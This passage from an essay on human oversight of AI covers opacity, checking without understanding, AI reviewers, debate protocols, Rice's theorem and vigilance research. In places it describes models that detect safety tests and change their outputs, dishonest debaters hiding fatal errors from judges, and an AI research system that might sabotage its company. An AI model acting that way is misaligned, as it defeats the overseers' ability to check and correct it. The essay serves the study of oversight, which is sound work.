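Philosophers and social scientists who study computers have drawn the line between fixable and unfixable limits differently. The philosopher Paul Humphreys wrote about simulations, in which a machine may take billions of steps to get from its starting data to its result. His paper "The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods" (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that bear on whether to believe the result. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. A process that is essentially opaque to humans could therefore be transparent to a faster mind.

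Essential opacity is much weaker than representational closure, since someone who doesn't know everything about a process can still know a great deal about it. A language model with 100 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, performs roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications for each word or part of a word it produces. A schoolchild could check any one of these steps, but a person checking one per second without sleeping would need more than 6,000 years to check them all. A second computer could repeat the whole calculation in moments and confirm the arithmetic, but this would not show whether the word was a good choice.

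Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, adds a time limit to the definition of opacity, so that a process is opaque when the person responsible for a decision cannot survey its steps soon enough. He notes that neither users nor engineers can do this for a language model as it runs, and he doubts that they could always do it afterwards. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) makes the stronger claim that systems based on neural networks are opaque in principle as well as in practice. This is plausible if "in principle" has Humphreys's meaning, but it leaves open how much people can learn about these systems by testing them.

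Jenna Burrell, who studies the social effects of technology, was more interested in why particular people cannot see how a system reaches its decisions. In "How the Machine 'Thinks'" (2016), she identifies three sources of opacity:

- Secrecy: a company or public body conceals how its system works, for example to keep an advantage over competitors. An independent auditor who promises confidentiality can get around this.
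- Lack of technical training: reading code is a specialist skill. Education can spread it more widely.
- Scale: a learned model may weigh so many factors, in such unfamiliar ways, that even an expert with full access cannot follow its reasoning. One of Burrell's examples is a spam filter that adds up weights attached to individual words. A person can look up any of the weights, but the total is not the kind of reason people give for calling a message spam.

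Her remedies for scale are more limited. Developers can simplify a model or test it for a specific fault such as discrimination, and institutions can decide not to use such models for some critical purposes. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, similarly distinguishes proprietary opacity, which comes from trade secrets, from complexity opacity, which often prevents experts as well as the public from understanding a system.

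More disclosure does not always help. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) classifies opacity by whether the company or system under scrutiny can adapt to disclosure. A trade secret is the simple case because a regulator can order the company to reveal it. A model that detects safety tests and changes its outputs is a harder case because publishing the details of a test could help the model recognize it.

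These accounts disagree about which limits can be removed partly because they address different questions. Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan because of a model's output. The model is secret until a court orders the bank to hand it over. She lacks the training to understand it, so she hires a statistician, who then faces the model's scale. Burrell would regard scale as different in kind from the first two obstacles, since neither disclosure nor education removes it. Humphreys would ask whether a being like the statistician could know every relevant step, and the answer would be no. Boudry and colleagues would count the statistician and her computer as mind extensions and expect further tools to bring further progress.

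All three could be right. The statistician may never follow the model's reasoning in full, but she can submit the same application a thousand times, changing only the postcode, and see whether the decision changes. That would show whether the model treats otherwise identical applicants differently because of where they live, which may be all the court wants to know.

### What a check requires

To check a claim, an overseer needs to know what it says and what would show it to be false, but does not need an intuitive grasp of the subject. A pupil can reject 36 as the number of a tesseract's edges without being able to picture a tesseract, and mathematicians accept some proofs that they have checked but cannot take in as a whole. The inability to imagine a subject (imaginative closure) therefore does not by itself prevent verification.

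Biologists can check the output of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, without knowing how the system produced it. According to The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, AlphaFold's predictions are extraordinarily accurate, but it offers no explanatory model that a person could internalize. Biologists test such predictions in a long-running competition called CASP. The organizers give entrants the chemical sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published, and then compare the predicted positions of the atoms with the measured ones.

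*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) describes a more general view of this kind, that people can establish that a black box is reliable without understanding its inner workings. It also discusses the philosopher Emily Sullivan, who argues that scientific understanding is limited by "link uncertainty" rather than by complexity or opacity. Link uncertainty is uncertainty about how well the evidence connects a model to what it is meant to represent. For example, doctors can learn from a program that sorts photographs of moles because they have independent evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer. If a program were designed to detect dishonesty from photographs of faces, knowing every step of its calculation would not make up for the lack of such evidence.

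An accurate representation can be hard to get. "This model is trustworthy" is too vague to test. A claim like "this model never sends customer data outside the company" is easier to test because it is clear what would violate it. Even a precise claim is hard to confirm beyond the cases tested. For example, the judges at CASP, a protein structure prediction competition, learn most about proteins similar to the ones they have measured.

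Imaginative closure can slow verification and cause people to miss errors, even though it doesn't make verification impossible. An expert physicist who senses an error knows which line of the calculation to check first, while a beginner has to go through all of them. An overseer with no feel for how a system works is in the beginner's position, and this matters more when there is more work to check.

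Understanding is also desirable for reasons other than verification. Abiri argues that people can recognize an authority's power over them as rightful only if they have reasons for its decisions that they can understand and evaluate, and that a system's measured accuracy does not replace those reasons. A correct loan refusal that no one can explain could pass every test and still fail to meet this standard.

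### AI systems as mind extensions

An AI tool that reviews another system's work may add nothing to what people can check if nobody has verified the tool. A company that uses one unverified model to approve another's output has two systems to verify, and if it adds a third to check the second, the third will need verifying too.

People had the same doubt about earlier instruments. In 1610 Martin Horky, who had looked through Galileo's telescope in Bologna, complained to the astronomer Johannes Kepler that it worked wonderfully on the Earth but deceived people when they pointed it at the sky. His complaint was reasonable, because observers could confirm what the telescope showed of a distant building by walking up to it but could not walk to Jupiter. Within a year other astronomers had used other telescopes to see the moons Galileo had reported around Jupiter, and the moons moved regularly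 enough for people to predict their positions.

Overseers can test an AI reviewer in similar ways, starting with cases whose answers they know. Suppose an AI reviewer checks the same 100 wrong outputs as the human reviewer who missed 50, and catches 80. If the person caught all 20 that the AI missed, no errors get past both, but if the person missed them too, 20 do. The AI scores 80% either way, so overseers have to compare which errors each reviewer missed. They also have to include faults that people would not have found, or the test will show only that the AI can do what people could already do. They can plant such faults deliberately, although planted faults may not resemble natural ones.

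Agreement between AI systems is weaker evidence than agreement between telescopes. Two models trained on much the same text may share the same mistakes, and a model, unlike a telescope, may behave differently when it is being tested. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* uses the term "self-referential opacity" for a still worse arrangement, in which the entity being examined also designs, runs and interprets the examination. A company would come close to this if it let one model write its software, choose the tests and report the results.

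An unverified AI system can extend what people can check when it supplies evidence that they can confirm by other means. If an AI reviewer reports that a payroll program fails on 29 February, an engineer can set the date and watch the program fail. The engineer then knows about a fault that a person might have missed, without having to trust the reviewer. A report that the reviewer found no faults adds much less, because the engineer has no comparable test to run and must rely on the reviewer's record on similar programs. Overseers who want to know that a system is safe usually need this second kind of report.

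### Soft limits under a deadline

The distinction between hard and soft limits also matters less to an overseer than to a philosopher of science. Science has no deadline, but an overseer may have to decide by Friday whether to release a program. A soft limit that takes longer than that to overcome will stop the overseer just as a hard limit would.

How much extra time helps depends on how quickly the steps of an inquiry get longer. Suppose the first step takes an hour and each later one takes an hour longer than the one before. A team with 40 hours can complete 8 steps, and one with 400 hours can complete 27. If each step instead takes twice as long as the last, the first team can complete 5 steps and the second only 8. Boudry and colleagues do not say how steeply the effort needed for understanding rises, and their optimism about science does not require them to, but an employer deciding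 whether to hire more reviewers needs to know.

Deadlines are harder to meet when the system keeps changing. *Update Opacity* (2026) uses the philosopher Joshua Hatherley's term for a user's inability to understand why an updated system gives a different output for the same input. The difficulty depends both on the user's abilities and on limits of time, role, workflow and institutional authority. A doctor who has spent months learning when to rely on a diagnostic program may have to relearn this after an update, and the hospital may not give her the time.

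Some of the work of checking a system can wait until after it fails. Schliesser describes how investigators use flight recorders and wreckage to reconstruct the causes of an aircraft crash, and how engineers use the findings to prevent another. He says that language models have no equivalent of the flight recorder, and that people may be unable to tell which instructions or internal states produced an unexpected output. This slows learning from mistakes and, in Boudry and colleagues' terms, makes the swamp deeper. Better records would remedy this, although Schliesser wonders whether they are possible at a reasonable cost.

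### Whether AI is passing out of human understanding

In June 2026 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a computer scientist at EPFL in Switzerland, warned in a *Science* editorial that AI may be outpacing people's understanding of it. *When the Creation Becomes Opaque* (Pettersen, 2026) quotes their fear that people will depend on systems they can "neither adequately understand nor effectively guide". TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* gives their reasons. AI systems increasingly help design other AI systems, so people can see that performance has improved but cannot explain how. TechRadar calls this operational opacity. Groups of AI agents may also begin to communicate in ways that diverge from human language and reasoning, which Horvitz and West call interactional opacity.

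*Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, a Radboud University preprint by Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), treats mysterianism as a view about human minds and calls it "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst" to extend it to machines that people built. Guest and her colleagues argue that engineers know a neural network's structure because they designed it, and also know its purpose and the mathematical function they trained it to approximate. They conclude that claims that nobody understands these networks use "understanding" without a technical meaning, and that such claims help to sell AI by making it seem mysterious.

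This is a good argument against treating neural networks as cases of cognitive closure. It is less reassuring to an overseer, who could know how a machine works without knowing what it will do. Guest and colleagues accept this, and say that all computational systems, from pendulums to databases, behave in ways people cannot predict or control. The equations for one pendulum hanging from another are short and well known, but tiny errors in measuring the starting position soon make a forecast useless. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* mentions a distinction by the philosopher Florian Boge that fits neural networks better, between opacity about how a network learns and opacity about what it learns. An engineer can know the training procedure completely and still not know whether it produced a model that would plant a weakness in a customer's software.

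People who understand a mechanism can rule out some outcomes even when they cannot predict what it will do. Nobody can say where the double pendulum will be in a minute, but it cannot swing higher than its energy allows. Similarly, engineers who cannot predict a model's next answer can be confident that it will not email a file from a computer with no network connection. Such limits let people verify some claims about a system's actions without understanding its reasoning.

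Horvitz and West are less pessimistic than the mysterians. They say that partial understanding is useful, particularly for catching risks early, and that AI systems that help develop themselves should produce explanations people can examine. Someone would have to check those explanations too. 刘 (2026), in a Chinese news report on the editorial (*《科学》：AI对人类的理解已开始超越人类对AI的理解*), says that they still see hope of keeping AI intelligible. They describe a soft limit that is becoming harder to overcome. If AI systems take over more of the design work, Guest and colleagues' premise that people designed the machines will also become less true, although people could still inspect the finished product.

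According to the Chinese report, Horvitz and West also think that monitoring what AI systems do is far from enough. In their view, people must also see how the systems are changing people's own goals and judgement, and must stay willing to question them. This is a problem for any verification that relies on testing, because the overseer decides what counts as a correct result. If years of working with a system have changed what a reviewer regards as good code, the system's output may pass the reviewer's tests without having improved. Horvitz and West also fear that people will gradually lose interest in understanding AI. Even the best tools would not fix this, because the problem would be a lack of motivation.

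The limits discussed in this section have different remedies, and some of them can affect the same overseer at once.

| Kind of limit | Where it comes from | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representational closure | The concepts that a type of mind can form | Electrons, for a monkey; consciousness, for people, if McGinn is right | None for that type of mind |
| Imaginative closure | The reach of intuition | Picturing a tesseract | Calculation and testing, which make the picture unnecessary for a check |
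| Limit of the bare mind | The range of unaided senses, memory and reasoning | Seeing ultraviolet light; modelling the climate | Instruments, writing, computers and other people |
| Soft limit | The rising cost of each further step | Tracing a fault through an ever larger program | More time, better tools or a narrower question |
| Essential epistemic opacity | A process with more relevant steps than the knower could ever know | Following every multiplication in a language model | None for that knower, who can still test the results |
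| Secrecy | A decision to withhold information | A bank's private lending model | Disclosure or a confidential audit |
| Lack of technical training | The overseer's education | A borrower who cannot read the model's code | Teaching or expert help |
| Scale | A mismatch between learned models and human reasoning | A spam filter that adds up the weights of many words | Simpler models, tests for specific faults, or a decision not to use the model |
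| Unverified AI tool | Missing evidence that the tool is reliable | An AI reviewer that reports no faults | Planted faults, and evidence that people can confirm by other means |

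## What can be proved about any checker

An overseer can check an AI system's work without being as capable as the system. Most people need several minutes with pencil and paper to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8051, but only a few seconds to check that 83 × 97 = 8051. The check is the same whether the answer came from a mathematician, a computer or a lucky guess. Some theorems in computer science show how much a weak checker can verify, and others show that no checker can verify everything.

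The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class NP contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, the factorization 8051 = 83 × 97 proves that 8051 is not prime. Most researchers believe that NP contains problems outside P, which would mean that checking a proof is sometimes much easier than finding one, but nobody has proved this. Polynomial time can be long by human standards. If checking a document of n lines takes n³ steps, a document of 1,000 lines takes a billion steps, and a person doing one step per second without a break would need almost 32 years.

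### Interactive proofs

Some true claims have no known short proof, but a checker can still test them by asking questions. A standard example concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. Giving the new labels proves that two graphs are isomorphic. Proving that two graphs are not isomorphic is harder, because there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to relabel even 20 points, and nobody knows how to write a short proof for every non-isomorphic pair.

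In the 1980s Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way for a weak checker to test the claim by questioning a prover, who may have unlimited computing power and may be lying:

1. The checker secretly picks one of the two graphs at random and shuffles its labels.
2. The checker shows the prover the shuffled graph and asks which of the two it came from.
3. If the prover answers wrongly, the checker rejects the claim. Otherwise they play another round.

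If the graphs are not isomorphic, a powerful enough prover always answers correctly. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled graph could equally well have come from either, so even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess, and it passes each round with probability 1/2. The chance of passing 20 rounds is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. The checker must keep its random choice secret, because a prover who knew it could cheat every time.

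The same method lets a checker confirm that a difference exists without being able to perceive it. Suppose a friend tells a colour-blind man that two otherwise identical balls differ in colour. He holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If she answers correctly 20 times in a row, she can almost certainly tell the balls apart, although he still doesn't know what the difference looks like.

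Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that this kind of questioning works for a very large class of problems. His theorem, IP = PSPACE, built on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan. IP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers a prover can establish to a polynomial-time checker by answering questions. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is deciding which player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves. A checker who could never work this out alone could become almost certain of the answer by questioning a prover who had. However, the theorem does not provide a way to find a prover that powerful.

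### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) applies a similar idea to AI systems. Two systems argue for different answers to a question, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's errors, so the judge does not have to know what to ask.

They illustrate this with a debate about how many primes there are in a range. There are six up to 16, but suppose one debater, Alice, says there are seven. She must also give a count for each half of the range, and at least one of these will be wrong. She says there are four primes from 1 to 8, which is true, and three from 9 to 16, which is false. Her opponent, Bob, challenges the false count, and she has to split that range too. After two more challenges she has to claim that 15 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 3 × 5. The judge has only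 had to add a few small numbers and check whether one number is prime. For the primes up to a billion, about 30 halvings would be enough.

Irving and colleagues observe that if both debaters play perfectly, a polynomial-time judge can settle any question in PSPACE. The proof uses the fact that every such question can be restated as whether Alice can win a game against Bob. She can if she has a move such that, whatever Bob replies, she has another move, and so on, until the game ends in a position the judge accepts. The judge looks only at the moves the debaters make, not at every move they could have made. Similarly, an amateur can judge a game of Go between two experts by checking that they follow the rules and counting the score at the end.

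The judge may not even need to understand the subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters might narrow their disagreement to whether one statement about "functors" follows from three others that both accept, and the judge could check that inference without knowing what a functor is. But the judge must be able to see the relevant evidence. For example, a debate about whether a coin landed heads won't help a judge who can't see the coin.

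Irving and colleagues offer the theorem only as an analogy, because they don't expect real AI systems to play perfectly. Their proposal depends on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say needs to be tested by experiment. In their own small test, the judge was a program that had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels. The program was right 59.4% of the time without a debate and 88.9% of the time when two debaters, one of them arguing for a wrong digit, chose the pixels. Experiments with human judges are a harder test of the claim.

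### Obfuscated arguments

A debater can know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the error. Dividing 2⁸⁰⁵⁰ by 8051 leaves a remainder of 2,274. If 8051 were prime, the remainder would be 1, so 8051 is not prime, but this calculation does not reveal its factors. Suppose Alice claims that 8051 is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 to 8050 into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows she is wrong, but to win he has to pick a range that contains a factor.

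With 8051, Bob could find the factor 83 by trying the possibilities. If the number were the product of two primes of 300 digits each, an ordinary computer could still do the remainder test quickly, but no known method would let it find a factor in a reasonable time. Bob would have to guess, and if he had to pick the one faulty part out of ten in each of three rounds, he would succeed in only one debate in 1,000. The judge could not distinguish Alice's false argument from a sound one. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020), after testing debate with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often make an argument whose fatal error was very hard to locate, and they had no solution.

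*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses a related weakness in the original theory, which let the honest debater use an exponential number of steps, more than any real system could take. In the new version, the honest debater needs only a polynomial number, even against an opponent who uses exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form people can judge. For a large program, this would mean explaining how every piece of the code works, so the debate would no longer save the programmers that work.

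### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) again breaks an argument into parts, but Bob no longer has to find the error. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into a few smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. They repeat the process with that claim until they reach one that a person can judge directly. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she names its direction correctly, and loses the same amount if she gets the direction wrong. Before the last round, Bob's error is any inconsistency between his probability for a claim and his probabilities for its parts.

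Suppose Alice has hidden one false claim among four, and neither she nor Bob can tell which it is. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so he gives each a 75% chance of being true but still says her whole argument fails. If Alice picks one and says his probability is too low, the claim is true three times out of four, and she gains 0.25 each time. The fourth time it is false, and she loses 0.75. Her average gain is zero, so hiding the error has not helped her.

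Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about this kind of debate. The first, completeness, is that an honest prover can secure a certain minimum reward against any estimator, provided that she can break the question into parts she can answer correctly and that the breakdown is stable. The other result, soundness, is that for every prover there is an estimator who needs not much more computing power and who limits her average reward to about

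(share of questions she answers correctly) × (the honest prover's minimum reward).

A prover who is right half the time can therefore expect only about half the honest minimum. Soundness does not require stability, so a dishonest prover gains nothing by choosing an unstable breakdown.

A breakdown is stable if small doubts about the parts cause only small doubts about the conclusion. More precisely, if each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where a smaller ρ means greater stability. Suppose eight of twelve studies find that a drug works, and two of those eight, chosen at random, are wrong. Each of the eight then has a 1/4 chance of being wrong, but the majority is certain to be lost, so ρ = 4. Now suppose a proof has 100 steps that must all be right, and exactly one, chosen at random, is wrong. Each step has only a 1% chance of being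 wrong, but the proof is certain to fail, so ρ = 100.

As a result, the method may reject a correct argument that depends on every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as erring on the side of safety and suggest that debaters could prove the mathematical parts of an argument in Lean and debate the rest.

The result shows that a suitable estimator exists but not how to train one, and the procedure the proof uses to construct it "cannot be run", because it needs the correct answers in advance. The bound on the estimator's size also contains a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of parts at each step. With ten parts this exceeds a billion, so Alice can use only a few at a time. The guarantee covers average rewards over many questions, not the verdict in any particular debate. The proof was also hard to check. The main theorem in an earlier preprint contained an error in the definition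 of stability, which three of the present authors found and corrected.

Even a flawless theorem is only part of the case for trusting an AI system. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) considers an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. To argue that debate had made the system safe, the company would have to show that the system had become good at debating, that good debating implies it is mostly honest, that it would not become much less honest in use, and that its work could tolerate some errors. The theorems bear mainly on whether good debating implies honesty.

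### Rice's theorem

Other theorems show that some checks are impossible. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. His proof constructs a program that does the opposite of whatever the supposed algorithm predicts. In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to properties of what programs compute. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of this kind, unless all programs have it or none do.

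The proof shows that an algorithm of this kind would also solve Turing's problem. Suppose a checker could tell, for every program, whether it would ever print a certain password. Take any program X and any input w, and write a new program that does the following:

1. Run X on w without printing anything.
2. If X stops, print the password.

The new program prints the password if and only if X stops on w. Running the checker on the new program would therefore show whether X stops on w, for any X and w. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this, so no such checker exists. The same construction works for other properties, with some other behaviour in place of printing the password.

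Rice's theorem concerns what programs compute, not how they are written, so a checker can still decide whether a program contains an instruction to open a network connection. The theorem rules out a checker that always gives a correct answer about what programs compute, but not one that sometimes answers "don't know". A checker that passes only programs without a network instruction will reject some harmless ones. But on a computer where that instruction is the only way to send data, it will never pass a program that sends data.

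### Claims that AI alignment is unverifiable

In a June 2026 preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita applies these results to AI. He argues that no algorithm can certify a truly general AI system as safe, either at one moment or as it modifies itself. He defines such a system as one that can carry out any computation and change its own program without limit. Rice's theorem then implies that no single algorithm can correctly judge the safety of all such systems.

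Real computers, however, have limited memory, so in principle someone could check every state that a given machine can be in. Gumbau Mezquita accepts this for any one fixed, finite system, but concludes from a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot that no algorithm can decide whether a safety property holds in every possible finite system. An overseer usually needs to check only one system, or a limited range of them, and the theorem does not rule that out.

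The computation that checking requires is a more serious obstacle. A machine with only 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could examine each one. Gumbau Mezquita argues that no verifier can be fast, pass every safe system and reject every unsafe one all at once. However, his results about computation concern the hardest cases, and some cases are easy. For example, a beginner can confirm that a chess position is checkmate, even though nobody can work through every possible game. Engineers can also accept a checker that rejects some safe systems, as the network check does.

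His argument about self-modification contains a gap. He proves that, for certain kinds of modification, no algorithm can decide for every system whether the next version will have the same safety status as the present one. He concludes that even if people know the present version is safe, no algorithm can decide whether the next one will be, but this does not follow. Suppose "safe" means that a program answers every question, and the modification replaces any program with one that never answers anything. This meets all the conditions of his theorem, yet the next version will be unsafe whether or not the present one is safe. The undecidable question in this example is whether the present version is safe.

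His conclusion is true for some other modifications. If the next version runs an arbitrary program chosen by the present one and answers questions only after that program stops, then predicting its safety requires solving Turing's problem. But he also claims that future safety can be certified only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute. A program that rewrites itself every day to print the next whole number is a counterexample, because it never stops changing, yet it is easy to prove that it will always print a number. Gumbau Mezquita notes that his theorem may not apply if designers allow only a small, fixed set of modifications.

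He also considers a chain of AI systems, each supervising the one before it. He argues that a supervisor able to check everything a general AI system might do must be a general AI system too, and so needs its own supervisor. However long the chain is, nobody has certified the last supervisor. This is a formal version of the problem a company faces when it uses one unverified model to approve another's work.

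The proof assumes that every supervisor can modify itself and carry out any computation. A proof checker such as Lean does not rewrite itself while it checks a proof, and it does not have to reproduce the reasoning used to find the proof. The simplest proof checkers are a few hundred lines long, so people can read them and write independent ones to compare. The chain of supervisors can therefore end at a simple program that people have checked, at least for claims that someone has proved formally. People would still have to trust the computer that runs the program and make sure that the formal claim matches what they meant.

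Gumbau Mezquita's argument about testing is sounder but narrower. For any finite set of tests fixed in advance, a system could behave well on those tests and badly on everything else. An overseer can make this less likely by choosing tests at random after the system's design is final. If a system fails on 1% of inputs, the chance that it passes 1,000 random tests is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. But a system that fails on one input in a billion will almost certainly pass them all. Gumbau Mezquita's argument does not cover a checker that reads the program, or a proof about it, instead of sampling its behaviour.

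These objections do not show that any existing AI system is safe, or that anyone knows how to verify one. Gumbau Mezquita says that whether a particular system ever violates its safety requirements is an empirical question that no general theorem can answer in advance, and he does not claim to have shown that self-modifying systems are unsafe.

### Programs that people can verify

Undecidability is a property of a whole class of questions, and individual questions in that class can still be easy to answer. Anyone can see, without a general method, that a program that prints the number 7 and ends will stop. Other short programs are much harder to judge. One starts from any positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps. Nobody has proved that it stops for every starting number, although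 mathematicians have studied the question since the 1930s.

A programmer who needs to be sure that this program stops can add a counter that ends it after 1,000 steps. The mathematical question remains open, but anyone can now see that the program will stop. However, it will stop too early for some numbers that would eventually have reached 1. Designers of larger systems make the same kind of trade-off when they avoid features that would make a proof difficult.

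This approach has worked for useful software. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that the C code of seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification says. The code was about 8,700 lines long and the proof about 200,000. The researchers designed the system with the proof in mind. They could not have taken an arbitrary program of the same length and relied on a general checker to decide whether it met its specification.

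Developers do not write a neural network line by line to meet a specification, so nobody is close to a comparable proof about everything a language model might do. Designers can instead verify a simpler program that limits the model's actions. If every payment must pass through a program that blocks amounts above £100, proving that the program works also proves that the model cannot make a larger payment, whatever the model computes. Gumbau Mezquita discusses a fixed monitor of this kind, called a shield, and proof-carrying code, in which an AI system must prove that an action is safe before taking it. A simple checker can confirm the proof, but the system cannot take a safe action if it has no short enough proof. Neither method helps with a requirement that nobody can state precisely, such as giving good advice.

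### Whether the theorems show a human limit

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, describe a case in which people seem to have the advantage over a machine. In their example, an AI checker judges whether programs will stop. The checker is accurate, meaning it never makes a false claim, but it can answer "don't know". People trust it, meaning they assume it is accurate. Panigrahy and Sharan then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code. The program runs forever if the checker answers that it will stop, and stops at once if the checker gives any other answer.

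An accurate checker cannot say that this program will stop, because the program would then run forever. Since the checker never says so, the program does stop, and people who assume the checker is accurate can prove this in a few lines. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and able to solve every problem for which people have a provably correct solution.

The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose used a related argument to claim that human minds can do things that no machine can. Panigrahy and Sharan do not make that claim, and they report a central objection to it, which is that people cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound either. People have the advantage in their example because they reason about the checker from outside it. A second AI system that assumed the first was accurate could give the same proof, and someone could then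 write another program to defeat the second system. People can be defeated in a similar way. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley proposed the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", which everyone except Lucas can consistently assert.

If human thought is a kind of computation, Rice's theorem limits people and machines equally, so replacing a human reviewer with a more capable AI system would not remove the limit. The theorem is therefore not evidence for or against a limit specific to humans, such as cognitive closure.

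The theorems about what weak checkers can do don't rule out such a limit either. The judge in the theory of debate never makes a mistake on a small step, but people do. A person who judged each step correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, would judge all 30 steps of the debate about primes up to a billion correctly only 74% of the time.

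## Laboratory evidence on attention, memory and trust in machines

The error rate of 1% per step in that example is an assumption. Psychologists have measured how often people go wrong on small judgements, and the rate depends heavily on how long someone has been watching for errors, how rare those errors are and what advice a machine has just given.

### Interacting variables

Two variables interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Suppose a discount brings a shop 10 extra sales on a weekday and 30 at a weekend. The two-way interaction is 30 − 10 = 20. If this interaction is 20 in summer but 5 in winter, there is also a three-way interaction of 20 − 5 = 15. A four-way interaction is the difference between two three-way interactions, and so on.

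Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, measured how many variables people can consider at once by asking participants to interpret graphs of interactions. The researchers chose interactions because it is hard to split one into smaller parts and still get the right answer. Participants were significantly slower and less accurate with four variables than with three, and with five variables, they did no better than chance. Halford and his colleagues concluded that four variables are about the most a person can handle together.

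The participants were academics used to reading such data, according to a summary quoted in the blog post *You can handle four variables at a time* (2005), so unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain the result. The University of Queensland (2005), where Halford worked, reported that their confidence fell along with their performance. This is fairly encouraging for oversight, since a reviewer who notices that a problem is too complicated can look for help.

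The result fits what psychologists know about memory. In *The Magical Mystery Four*, Nelson Cowan estimates that young adults can hold three to five meaningful items in their central memory store, but an item can be large. The digits 106617891945 are twelve items to most people, but three to someone who recognizes the dates 1066, 1789 and 1945. Boing Boing's *How many variables can humans process?* (2005) gives the example of a baker who thinks "add all the eggs" rather than thinking of each egg. Experienced programmers can similarly treat a familiar routine as one item. When people can't group things this way, the university warned, they may fall back on a simpler version of the task that leaves something out, especially under time pressure or in unusual circumstances.

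Halford's participants were already looking at a diagram, so a diagram alone does not remove the limit, but arithmetic does. If each of five variables has two values, there are 2⁵ = 32 averages, and the five-way interaction is the sum of 16 of them minus the sum of the other 16. Anyone with a pencil can work this out without keeping more than two numbers in mind. The blog post's "hard limit" of four variables applies only to someone who has to take in the whole problem at once.

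A reviewer still has to suspect that the variables interact. If a program fails for only one combination of five on/off settings, reviewers may not think to try it. An automatic test can try all 32 combinations, but 30 such settings would have more than a billion.

### Long watches

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could search for submarines before he began to miss them. The psychologist Norman Mackworth, who published his results in 1948, tested this with a pointer on a blank clock face. The pointer moved one step every second, but twelve times in each half-hour it jumped two steps. Servicemen watched it for two hours and pressed a key when they saw a double jump. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than 25% in each later half-hour.

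Men in Mackworth's experiments kept up their initial performance if they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, or if Mackworth told them after each signal whether they had caught it. Without either change, they missed about 16 of every hundred signals at the start and about 26 later in the watch. Either change prevented the increase, but rest did not reduce the initial 16 misses.

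Mackworth's signals vanished within a second, whereas a faulty line of code stays on the screen. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same contrast with X-ray screening, where an image remains until the expert moves on. The decline over a watch is therefore more relevant to monitoring an AI agent as it works than to reviewing its output afterwards. Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, expects reliable language models to make their supervisors complacent in the same way. He conjectures that output that sounds careful and self-critical could make this worse.

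### Rare targets

People who review finished work miss more errors when errors are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools among other objects in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

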